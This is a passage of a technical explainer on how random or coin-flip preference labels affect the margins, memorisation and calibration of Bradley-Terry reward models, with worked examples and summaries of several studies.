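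Both behaviours appear if we return to the original two pairs and add two opposing labels on a pair with a difference of (1, 0). The added labels can't be separated, and they fix the best value of w₁ at zero. They don't affect w₂, which keeps growing as before. Contradictions that the model can't resolve therefore limit only the weights on the features involved in them.

### Where the weights go in the long run

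The theorem by Soudry and colleagues also specifies the direction in which the weights grow. On separable data, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = v log t + ρ(t),

where v is the shortest weight vector that gives every labelled winner a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and at worst grows like log log t.

In the two-pair example, v is (0, 10) for contradictory labels and (1, 0) for agreeing ones. With contradictory labels, each tenfold increase in t late in training adds about 2.3 to the margins on the training pairs, as with a single label, but about 23 to the margin on the new pair. Margins grow slowly in t because the growth is logarithmic, but v multiplies the logarithm, and contradictions between similar pairs make v long.

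The proof assumes separable data, a score that is linear in fixed features, and plain gradient descent with a sufficiently small constant learning rate and no weight decay or early stopping. The loss must also approach zero exponentially as the margin rises, which the Bradley-Terry loss does. The starting weights don't matter. The main conclusion doesn't require a small learning rate. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t at any constant learning rate, even one so large that the loss oscillates at first. The weights stay bounded in the directions where the data are not separable.

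### Sensitivity near certainty

Large margins also push probabilities close to 0 or 1, where a small difference in probability can correspond to a large difference in margin. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) study how a small error in one learned probability affects the others. In the Bradley-Terry model, the margin of A over B is the margin of A over C plus the margin of C over B, so any two of these preferences determine the third.

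In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, A beats C 99% of the time in the data and C beats B 2% of the time, which implies that A beats B 67% of the time. Two models learn the second probability exactly but miss the first by about one percentage point, in opposite directions. The model that learned 98.01% gives A a 50% chance of beating B, while the one that learned 99.99% gives A a 99.5% chance. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula yields 99.5%.) The gap is this large because 98.01% corresponds to a margin of 3.9 and 99.99% to a margin of 9.2, so the two models' margins for A over B also differ by 5.3.

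That difference barely changes the training loss. On a label ranking A above C, the loss is 0.020 for one model and 0.0001 for the other. Once a model fits a label well, the label's margin can change a lot with almost no effect on the loss, and the margins on other comparisons change with it.

This extreme sensitivity occurs only in a small region. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, if we picked the two known probabilities uniformly at random, the third would change more than twice as fast as the first in about 7% of cases and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. But hard labels push the learned probabilities towards 0 and 1, where this region lies. The analysis takes the learned probabilities as given and involves no training, so it describes how far an error would spread but not how often such errors arise.

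### Capacity, training time and weight decay

Greater capacity makes it easier for a model to separate contradictory pairs. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model with at least as many effective dimensions as training examples. The labels come from a true logistic model with a constant level of randomness, so no weights could predict all new labels correctly. The training labels are still separable with probability 1. If gradient descent runs forever, the expected loss on new examples goes to infinity. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the loss on new data was low partway through training and rose as the model came to fit every training label.

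More capacity doesn't always make predictions on new pairs worse. Suppose each of the two pairs had a detail that appears nowhere else, such as a rare name. The model would still need a weight of 10 on each detail to reach a margin of 1, but it would only be memorising the two pairs, and a new pair containing neither name would be unaffected. The harm comes from details that vary slightly within the contradictory pairs and widely within other pairs. Length and formatting are plausible examples.

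For gradient descent with small steps, doubling the number of epochs has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional image classifier and compared it at epochs 50 and 4,000. Over that period, the length of its last layer's weight vector roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The loss on validation images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 even though the error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, because the model grew more confident in its mistakes.

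Early stopping takes advantage of the fact that the model learns shared features faster than small details. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves that, in neural networks with more parameters than they need, gradient descent fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the corrupted ones while the weights remain close to their starting values. In that setting, correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar examples. Coin-flip labels have no correct majority, but they roughly cancel on shared features, so early stopping should keep the reward margins on these pairs small if there are enough labels.

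Weight decay, which penalises large weights, works in much the same way. If we add a penalty of 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss in the two-pair example, the contradictory training pairs end up with a margin of 0.095, a probability of 52%. When the labels agree, the same penalty leaves a margin of 2.1, or 89%. The penalty affects the contradictory pairs far more because a margin based on a small detail needs a much larger weight. It doesn't remove the problem, since the new pair still has a margin of 0.95, or 72%.

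Wu and colleagues show that stopping training at time t gives weights similar to those from training to the optimum with a penalty of 1/(2t) times the squared length of the weight vector. The two weight vectors point at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415. The match is much closer in the two-pair example, where stopping at t = 10 gives w₂ = 0.98 and the penalty gives 0.95. They also prove that with the right stopping time, the expected loss approaches its lowest possible value as the data grow, but their theorem's choice of that time requires knowing the true weights.

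Both remedies limit the effect of coin-flip labels by suppressing small details, which also makes real distinctions harder to learn. A correct solution to a programming problem may differ from a wrong one by a single character. Xie and colleagues compared the categories of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and found that the two answers' representations were closest together, and the gradients weakest, on reasoning problems.

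### Adam and the training of actual reward models

Reward models are usually trained with AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam, so the speeds calculated above don't carry over directly. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. In the two-pair example, with both pairs in every batch, this removes one of the two factors of 0.1, so w₂ reaches 10 when t is about 10 instead of 136. This removes much of the small detail's disadvantage, so stopping early loses some of its protective effect.

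Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that the logarithmic law doesn't hold for Adam either. For linear models on separable data, the training loss eventually falls exponentially in the sum of the learning rates used so far, so the margins grow at least in proportion to that sum. The proof omits the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, but only once the gradients are extremely small. The proof also assumes that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, the direction in which the weights grow can change, depending on the dataset.

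Actual training runs are short compared with those the theorems describe. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained each Bradley-Terry model for one epoch on HelpSteer2-Preference, with 64 pairs per batch and learning rates between 0.0000005 and 0.000005. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. Even at the highest rate, a thousand steps would move a weight by only about 0.005, so no weight in the final layer could get close to 10. But the network has billions of other weights, and their small changes add up.

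Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured which part of the reward difference grows. They write the difference as the product of three quantities: the length of the final layer's weight vector, the distance between the two answers' representations, and the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the difference in representations. In all four models they examined, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters, the weight vector's length started at about 1 and stayed near it. The distance between representations grew throughout the single epoch of training. Its spread also grew, with a lengthening tail of pairs that were very far apart.

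A deep network can also enlarge the feature itself instead of the weight on it, a case that theorems about fixed features don't cover. If the earlier layers multiply the exclamation-mark feature by 10, the difference of 0.1 becomes 1, and a final weight of 1 is enough to fit both contradictory labels. A new pair that originally differed by 1 now differs by 10, so its margin is 10, as before.

The growing spread is not by itself evidence of contradictory labels. Hong and colleagues used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human annotators, so the labels were not coin flips. The Bradley-Terry loss also falls as margins grow on consistent labels, and the experiment doesn't measure how much contradictory labels would add to the spread. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that memorisation was concentrated on easy pairs with a strong human preference,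 which gives some reason to doubt that reward models devote most of their capacity to resolving contradictions.

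## In experiments, do random labels inflate reward margins or shrink them?

When researchers spread random labels evenly over a dataset and test the reward model on new pairs, its margins shrink. The evidence that random labels inflate margins is less direct. Several teams have found that reward models memorise their training pairs, or get worse when they train on the same pairs again, but none has shown that coin-flip labels are the cause. In the most detailed study of memorisation, the models memorised clear preferences more than close ones.

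### Training on near-zero pairs alone

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) came close to training a reward model on coin-flip labels alone. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and used them to calculate the preference strength of every training pair. They then sorted the pairs by strength, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model from scratch on each tenth.

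The pairs between the 20% and 40% marks had strengths near zero. Models trained on these two tenths picked the labelled winner in about half of the validation pairs, roughly what chance would give. Models trained on the lowest two tenths, where strength was negative, did worse than chance, and models trained on the top six tenths did better. The near-zero pairs probably include many coin flips, since GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 54% of such pairs in the validation set.

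Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a model with 50% accuracy can have margins of any size. Models with margins of 0.1 and 10 in random directions are both right half of the time, but their validation losses would differ. If a model is right on half of the pairs and all its margins have size m, its average loss is m/2 + log(1 + e^−m).

| Size of every margin | Average loss at 50% accuracy |
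|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 5.00 |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues plot the validation loss of all ten models on an axis that reaches 6, so at least one model probably had very large margins. That model may not be one of the two trained on near-zero pairs. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), the conference version of the work, includes a plot of only the lowest two tenths, with their original labels and with the labels reversed. That plot's loss axis also reaches 6, so the highest losses may come from wrong labels. A model that is right on only 35% of pairs reaches a loss of 6 with margins of about 9.

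When Wang, Zheng and colleagues discuss the tenths, they mention a rising validation loss only for the one with the strongest preferences. Its training loss also fell faster than that of the other tenths, and they read this combination as a sign of overfitting. The labels in this tenth are far from random. In one strong pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the labelled winner refuses while the other response offers an address. The ten original models gave the refusal an average margin of 9.2. Evidently, clear labels alone can make a model overconfident.

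The ten original models also provide some evidence against inflation. They had trained on every pair in the dataset, yet about a quarter of the pairs ended up with negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the answer labeled worse above the other. If training on each label had greatly raised that pair's margin, few pairs would have negative strength.

Training on a label sometimes barely separated the two answers. In one such pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. The average margin was 0.003 and the standard deviation between models was 0.22, so a typical model gave the labelled winner a probability of between 45% and 55%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the standard deviation was lower for pairs in the middle of the ranking than for those at either end, so the near-zero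 averages are unlikely to result from large positive and negative margins cancelling out.

However, sorting by strength after training creates a selection effect, because it picks out the pairs whose labels the models did not fit. A coin-flip pair whose label the models had memorised would have a positive strength and sit in a higher tenth, among the clear preferences.

### Training on the same pairs again

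*Command A* (2025) describes how the AI company Cohere trained the reward model for its language model of the same name. Cohere's reward models tended to memorise heavily, and their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data. The first was a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which a group of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs and a much lower learning rate.

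The collapse in Cohere's second epoch is evidence against training twice on the same pairs, but we can learn little from it about coin-flip labels. It resembles what the theory predicts, which is that each further epoch repeats the same coin flips and drives their margins up. However, Cohere trained on soft labels, which have finite optimal margins. The optimal margin was 6.9 for its most reliable pairs, which had a target of 0.999, and zero for reliable ties, which had a target of 0.5. A second epoch can therefore do damage even when the optimum is finite. Cohere also doesn't separate close pairs from clear ones, so its results don't show how the coin-flip labels contributed.

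Verhoeven and colleagues saw a milder decline. They trained reward models for three epochs on two datasets, although validation loss and accuracy were best after one. Between the first and third epochs, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on the other. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as one would expect from memorisation, because the model had already trained on those pairs and their labels. Five of the runs continued to ten epochs, and the loss kept falling in steps.

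Zhu and colleagues' experiment with simulated labels on HH-RLHF comes closer to testing randomness, because labels were closer to coin flips when the two answers were more evenly matched. Held-out cross-entropy rose after an epoch or two. Growing margins or a growing number of wrong rankings could explain the rise, and cross-entropy alone isn't enough to tell which occurred.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports margins for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and tested on RewardBench. The model ranked 433 pairs wrongly. In those pairs it scored the worse answer 3.8 points higher on average, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong answer. The largest of these margins was about 20.

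A Bradley-Terry model trained on ordinary data can therefore be extremely confident and wrong on pairs it has never seen. But Afsharrad and colleagues added no noise in this comparison, and HelpSteer2 contains an unknown share of coin-flip labels. The errors could come from those labels, from overconfidence learned on clear pairs, or from differences between HelpSteer2 and RewardBench.

### Which pairs do reward models memorise?

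If inflation comes from memorising coin flips, memorisation should be strongest on close pairs. Of the studies covered here, only Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation pair by pair. They drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset, so that 20 models trained on any given pair and five did not. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models gave to the labelled winner, minus the average probability that the other five gave to it. For example, averages of 0.85 and 0.60 give a score of 0.25.

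One dataset was PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs. PRISM's users rated each answer from 1 to 100, so the difference between two ratings gives a human margin, which measures how strongly that user preferred the winner. The other was an English-language subset of Community Alignment, with about 137,000 pairs. Its users only picked the best of four answers, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the human margin from prompts that several users had answered.

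Coin-flip pairs can score high because a model that has not seen the label gives the labelled winner a probability of about 50% on average. Memorising the label completely would therefore produce a score of nearly 0.5. A pair that the model would get right with 95% confidence without seeing the label can't score more than 0.05.

Verhoeven and colleagues nevertheless found the most memorisation where the human margin was large. They trained a small neural network to predict the scores from features of each pair, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. In PRISM, the probability on training pairs rose steadily with the human margin, but the probability on held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. The average size of the human margin's contribution was 0.35 for training pairs and 0.11 for held-out pairs in PRISM, and 0.83 and 0.38 in Community Alignment.

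The Bradley-Terry loss does not obviously explain this, because at a given reward margin, the gradient with respect to that margin is the same however strong the human preference was. Two mechanisms could still produce it. Contradictory labels on close pairs cancel on the features those pairs share, leaving only small details that the model learns slowly. Answers that a user rates far apart are also likely to differ more in their representations, and a greater distance produces a larger update. Consistent with the second mechanism, the models fitted PRISM's training labels less well when the same language model had written both answers.

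A large human margin means the label wasn't a coin flip, but the label can still be unpredictable. One user may rate a blunt political answer 95 and a neutral one 5, while another does the reverse. Both labels are firm, and together they form a divided pair. The model would have to memorise such labels because nothing in the answers shows which kind of user was judging. This could explain why the human margin mattered so much on training pairs and so little on held-out ones. It can't be the full explanation, since the pairs on politically controversial topics tended to have middling probabilities both in training and when held out.

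Verhoeven and colleagues also measured how evenly users' choices in Community Alignment were spread over the answers to a prompt. The models memorised less when the choices were more evenly spread. The theory for many labels on one pair predicts this, because opposing labels pull the margin back towards zero. But a prompt with only one user can't show disagreement, so the measure may partly reflect whether a prompt has one label or several.

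Some labels did require memorisation because they broke a general pattern. In PRISM, the pairs that models got right only after training on them often had a very short winner, sometimes a single word. The models had learned that longer answers tend to win, so they could fit these labels only as exceptions. A coin-flip label would likewise need memorising if it favoured the shorter answer, but not if it favoured the longer one. Coin-flip labels may therefore cause memorisation mainly when they contradict a pattern the model has already learned.

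Verhoeven and colleagues call the overall pattern misallocated memorisation. In their view, an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious pairs and memorise only difficult ones with small margins. That makes sense if the difficult pair has a right answer that the rules miss, but not if its label is a coin flip, because memorising a random label teaches the model nothing about which response is better.

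Several features of the study limit how far its result carries over to other reward models:

- **Small models.** The main runs used a model with 1 billion parameters. A smaller set of runs with 3 billion parameters showed slightly more memorisation and almost the same ranking of features.
- **Partial training.** To save computation, the models used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, here 2% of the total. Earlier studies found that models trained this way memorise less than fully trained ones.
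- **A changed loss.** For PRISM, the training loss included the human margin, sorted into four levels from 0 to 1. The reward margin had to exceed this amount before the push fell below 0.5. At a reward margin of zero, a label with the highest level pushes with a strength of 0.73 instead of 0.5, so the loss itself favours fitting pairs with large human margins. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of the term, but says that it follows *Llama 2*, which subtracts it.)
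- **Few held-out runs.** Only five models per pair supply the held-out average, which makes the scores noisy. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation scores on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

The changed loss is the most serious of these problems because it could produce the main result by itself. Community Alignment provides a partial check. It has no ratings from which to build such a loss term, yet the human margin was an even stronger predictor there. However, its human margins are estimates.

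The score also measures changes in probability, which are small once the probability is close to 1. If training raises the probability of the labelled winner from 98% to 99.99%, the score is only 0.02, although the margin has grown from 3.9 to 9.2. The score therefore understates inflation on pairs the model already gets right. This makes the result harder to reconcile with the simple account of coin flips, because the score misses the most inflation on the clear pairs.

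### Flipping labels at random

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the winner and loser in randomly chosen pairs from four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The datasets were HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (where AI models produced both the answers and the preferences), SafeRLHF (which concerns safety), and votes from the chatbot comparison site run by LMSYS.

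Flipping 30% of the labels is equivalent to replacing 60% of them with coin flips, since a coin flip agrees with the original label half of the time. If a share p of annotators prefers an answer, the share of labels that favour it after flipping is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

For a 95% preference this gives 68%, and the ideal margin falls from 2.94 to 0.75.

| Share of annotators who prefer A | Ideal margin | Share of labels for A after 30% flips | Ideal margin after 30% flips |
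|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 69.6% | 0.83 |

The ideal margin can't exceed 0.85, however strong the preference, because at least 30% of the labels always contradict that preference. Flipping labels shrinks large margins the most but never changes which answer should score higher, so a model with enough data could lose most of its confidence without becoming less accurate.

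The experiment broadly matches this prediction. As the share of flipped labels grew, the probabilities that the models gave to the better answers on RewardBench moved towards 50%. This happened for all models and datasets, though to differing extents. A probability near 50% means a margin near zero, so this is direct evidence that random labels can shrink margins on new pairs.

Shen and colleagues found that models trained on HH-RLHF and the LMSYS votes approached 50% sooner than the others, and suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with. This is plausible because existing noise adds to the effect of new flips. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and a random 30% of all labels are then flipped, a 95% preference shows up in only 61% of the labels. The ideal margin is then 0.44, compared with 0.75 if the labels had been clean before the flipping.

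Accuracy held up less well than the paper's summary implies. Shen and colleagues write that flipping labels has no effect on performance until 30 to 40% of them are wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy on each dataset's own evaluation pairs. These percentages understate the loss, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If the peak were 70%, for example, keeping 95% of it would mean 67% accuracy, while keeping 79% would mean 55%, which is only about a quarter of the original lead over guessing. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, all four models kept at least 93%.

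Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because flipping leaves less information in each label. When 60% of annotators prefer A, flipping reduces A's lead over an even split from 10 percentage points to 4. Detecting a lead that is 2.5 times smaller takes about six times as many labels. Public datasets are often large enough for this. Shen and colleagues found that 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy obtained with all of it. Yet models trained on HH-RLHF with flipped labels kept only 79 to 93% of their peak accuracy, a larger loss than that finding would lead us to expect. Some of the extra loss may come from fitting the flipped labels. If so, memorisation lowers accuracy even in an experiment where margins shrink overall.

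For a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the expected calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Flipping can reduce this error only if the original model was overconfident, so that the underconfidence caused by flipping partly offsets it. If a perfectly calibrated model then fit the flipped labels perfectly, it would give an answer a 68% chance when 95% of annotators prefer it, an error of 27 percentage points.

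### Replacing labels at random

Afsharrad and colleagues tested higher levels of randomness, but with a different loss. Preferences in their data have seven levels, from "much worse" through a tie to "much better", and their model learns thresholds that divide the reward margin into seven ranges. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded level, plus a penalty on large thresholds that keeps the rewards small. In runs without the penalty, the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers grew throughout training, both on training pairs and on new ones.

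The noise experiment replaced a share of the HelpSteer2 labels with levels drawn uniformly at random. Training ran for five epochs, and testing used clean data.

| Labels replaced | Average accuracy on RewardBench | Average accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing half of the labels with random levels is milder than flipping 30% of them, as Shen and colleagues did. A random level favours the wrong answer three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven, so about 21% of the clear preferences are reversed and another 7% become ties. The model kept three-quarters of its advantage over random guessing on RewardBench, which again shows that moderate random noise weakens a model's rankings but doesn't destroy them.

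The run with 100% random labels is more informative about memorisation. The network had about a million times as many parameters as there were training pairs (8,677), so it could surely have fitted random labels given enough time. But over five epochs its performance on the training pairs barely improved. With the original labels, a model of the same kind predicted the exact level on 60% of its training pairs.

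The short training run probably explains much of this. With 64 pairs per batch, five epochs amount to about 680 steps, and the learning rate peaked at 0.000001, so Adam would typically move a weight by less than 0.001 over the whole run. That was enough to learn a pattern that thousands of labels supported, but apparently not enough to learn thousands of unrelated exceptions. The ordinal loss and its penalty may also have made memorisation harder, so the result doesn't establish that a Bradley-Terry model would resist random labels equally well.

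Even this model departed from chance in some categories. It chose the better answer on 67% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs and only 40% of RM-Bench's safety pairs. Training on noise, or the language model it started from, had apparently left it with some systematic biases. Accuracy again doesn't show whether the margins were large or small.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to real coin flips, although they don't describe it that way. They moved labels up or down by one level, with equal probability. A tie then becomes a slight preference for one answer or the other at random, which is a coin-flip label. No preference changes direction, though a slight preference may become a tie. When they shifted every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, against 84.3% with the original labels. Shifting smaller shares of the labels gave 80.8 to 82.9%, with no steady trend.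 Random labels confined to ties thus seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least under a loss designed for graded preferences. Margins under this kind of noise remain unmeasured.

### Why the results differ

Flipping the label on an evenly matched pair doesn't change its odds, because the label was already a coin flip. All the shrinkage in the table of ideal margins comes from pairs with a real preference, where flipping creates wrong labels. Shen and colleagues' experiment is therefore mostly about wrong labels, even though it is often natural to call its noise random.

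Coin-flip labels that occur only on evenly matched pairs are not noise for a Bradley-Terry model, because a margin of zero correctly predicts a 50% preference. They also leave the ideal margin for a 95% preference at 2.94. They can still affect clear pairs indirectly. If a dataset contains many evenly matched pairs of a list and a piece of prose, the opposing labels pull the weight on that difference towards zero. A model too small to distinguish these pairs from those where annotators prefer the list will then lose confidence on both.

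The direction of the effect also depends on whether a study measures margins on its training pairs or on new ones, how often the model sees each pair, and how many labels each pair has. The studies test some of these conditions more than others.

| Pairs tested | Labels in training | Random labels on clear and close pairs alike | Random labels mainly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | One per pair, one epoch | Untested | Untested |
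| Training pairs | One per pair, several epochs | Afsharrad and colleagues: hardly any fit when all labels are random, with an ordinal loss | Verhoeven and colleagues: less memorisation than on clear pairs in PRISM |
| Training pairs | Several per pair | Untested | Verhoeven and colleagues: less memorisation in Community Alignment where users disagree |
| New pairs | One per pair | Shen and colleagues: margins shrink. Afsharrad and colleagues: accuracy falls after five epochs | Zhu and colleagues: loss rises after one or two epochs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues: accuracy is about 50% after training on near-zero pairs alone |
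| New pairs | Several per pair | Untested | Untested |

The most important gap in the evidence concerns single-epoch training, which is how most developers train. In a single epoch, each coin-flip label pushes its own margin up once, and none of these studies recorded how far. For new pairs, none of the studies reports margins after both one epoch and several at the same noise level, so the predicted change from small margins early in training to large ones later is untested.

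The evidence for the close-pairs column is also weaker than the evidence for the other column. Verhoeven and colleagues used the datasets' existing labels and could not know which were coin flips. Zhu and colleagues knew the true odds of their simulated labels but reported the loss, not the margins. Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed the clear pairs, so their models had no real preferences to learn alongside the random labels.

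A more decisive experiment would start with pairs that many annotators have judged, to identify those on which they split evenly. One reward model would train on a fresh coin flip for each evenly split pair, and another on a soft label of 0.5. All other labels would be identical. Comparing the two models' margins after each epoch, on the evenly split pairs and on new ones, would show how much of the inflation comes from the coin flips.

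## What happens to the model's calibration?

Coin-flip labels can worsen a reward model's calibration without changing its accuracy. On a truly even pair, a model that gives one answer a 90% chance of winning is right half the time, and so is a model that gives it 51%. However, the expected Brier score and cross-entropy change with the model's confidence.

| Probability given to one answer | Expected Brier score | Expected cross-entropy |
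|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 2.31 |
| 99.9% | 0.50 | 3.45 |

The expected Brier score on a coin-flip pair can't exceed 0.50, but the expected cross-entropy keeps growing by about 0.5 for each unit added to the margin. A few coin-flip pairs with huge margins can therefore dominate a test set's cross-entropy while hardly affecting its Brier score. Cross-entropy also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Predicting 90% on an even pair raises cross-entropy by 0.51 over the best possible prediction, while predicting 50% on a pair whose true probability is 90% raises it by 0.37. The Brier score rises by 0.16 in both cases.

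Multiplying every margin by the same positive number leaves a model's accuracy unchanged. Suppose a model ranks 75% of the test pairs correctly, with a margin of 1.1 on each. It assigns a 75% probability to the higher-scored response in every pair, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its cross-entropy is 0.56. If further training triples every margin, the model still ranks 75% of the pairs correctly, but the probability it assigns to the higher-scored response rises to 96%. Its cross-entropy rises to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning each response a 50% probability.

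### Confidence on agreed, tied and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less confident where people disagree. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair:

- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each one, choosing an answer or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant.
- **HelpSteer2** supplied about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored both answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two scores served as that person's preference.

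A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. The rule includes some slips and some coin flips, so the study also looked at a stricter subset, in which each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, one on the majority vote for each pair and the other on every annotator's label as a separate example. All the models started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training ran for up to ten epochs, and they kept the best-performing checkpoint, so the results don't come from models left to overfit. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, on 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2.

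| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority votes | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority votes | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed (nobody preferred the minority answer) | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Ties (most annotators called a tie) | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Sharply divided (the stricter subset) | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
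| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

These figures can't fall below 50%, because they are the probabilities the model gives to the response it prefers, not the one the annotators prefer. A model with a margin of +0.68 on half of the ties and −0.68 on the other half would favour neither side overall, but the table would still show 66%.

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes was as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones, and most confident on the sharply divided pairs. On HelpSteer2, its confidence was 3 points lower on divided pairs than on agreed ones. Some groups contain only about 70 pairs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

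The ties are the closest pairs in this experiment to coin flips. Converted back into margins, the models' averages on ties were roughly half to two-thirds of those on agreed pairs. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore partly learn which pairs are evenly matched, but it gives little or no sign of which pairs people will disagree on.

The models could be well calibrated despite their high confidence on divided pairs. If 85% of people prefer answer A, four annotators will still disagree with one another about 48% of the time, and 85% is still the right probability for a model to give A in those cases. A fairer check compares a model's average confidence across all pairs with how often individual annotators chose the answer it scored higher.

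| Training labels | Average confidence | Share of annotators' choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority votes | 76.2% | 66.3% |
| MultiPref, all labels | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| HelpSteer2, majority votes | 72.5% | 68.3% |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 68.8% | 67.8% |

Training on majority votes left the MultiPref model about 10 points overconfident and the HelpSteer2 model about 4 points. Training on all labels removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The comparison is rough because ties count towards the average confidence, but the response the model prefers can never match a tie.

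Training on all labels lowered confidence on every kind of pair. On MultiPref, the average margins shrank by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 in all four groups. The resulting model gave the response it scored higher a 66.9% probability of being preferred on pairs where annotators agreed, and 66.3% on pairs where they were divided. Its confidence matched its overall accuracy, but was probably too low on the agreed pairs and too high on the divided ones.

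Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin could distinguish the sharply divided pairs from the agreed pairs, using a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The four Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that also output a variance reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so the text contains some information about disagreement that the Bradley-Terry margins don't reflect.

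### Soft labels against majority votes

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested hard labels more directly in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained pairs of Bradley-Terry models on the same comparisons, one with the share of votes as a soft label and the other with the majority's choice as a hard label. A tie counted as half a vote for each side. The votes came from people in three datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and from ten existing reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM.

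With a 3-billion-parameter model, soft labels produced smaller margins than hard labels, as the theory predicts. Fang and colleagues then measured accuracy and calibration on two tests. RewardBench mostly pairs a good answer with a clearly flawed one, while PPE-P consists of people's votes between chatbot answers. Each cell below shows the soft-label result, then the hard-label result.

| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | RewardBench cross-entropy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score | PPE-P cross-entropy |
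|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7% / 58.6% | 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.73 / 1.13 | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.70 / 0.89 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% / 69.0% | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.90 | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.91 |
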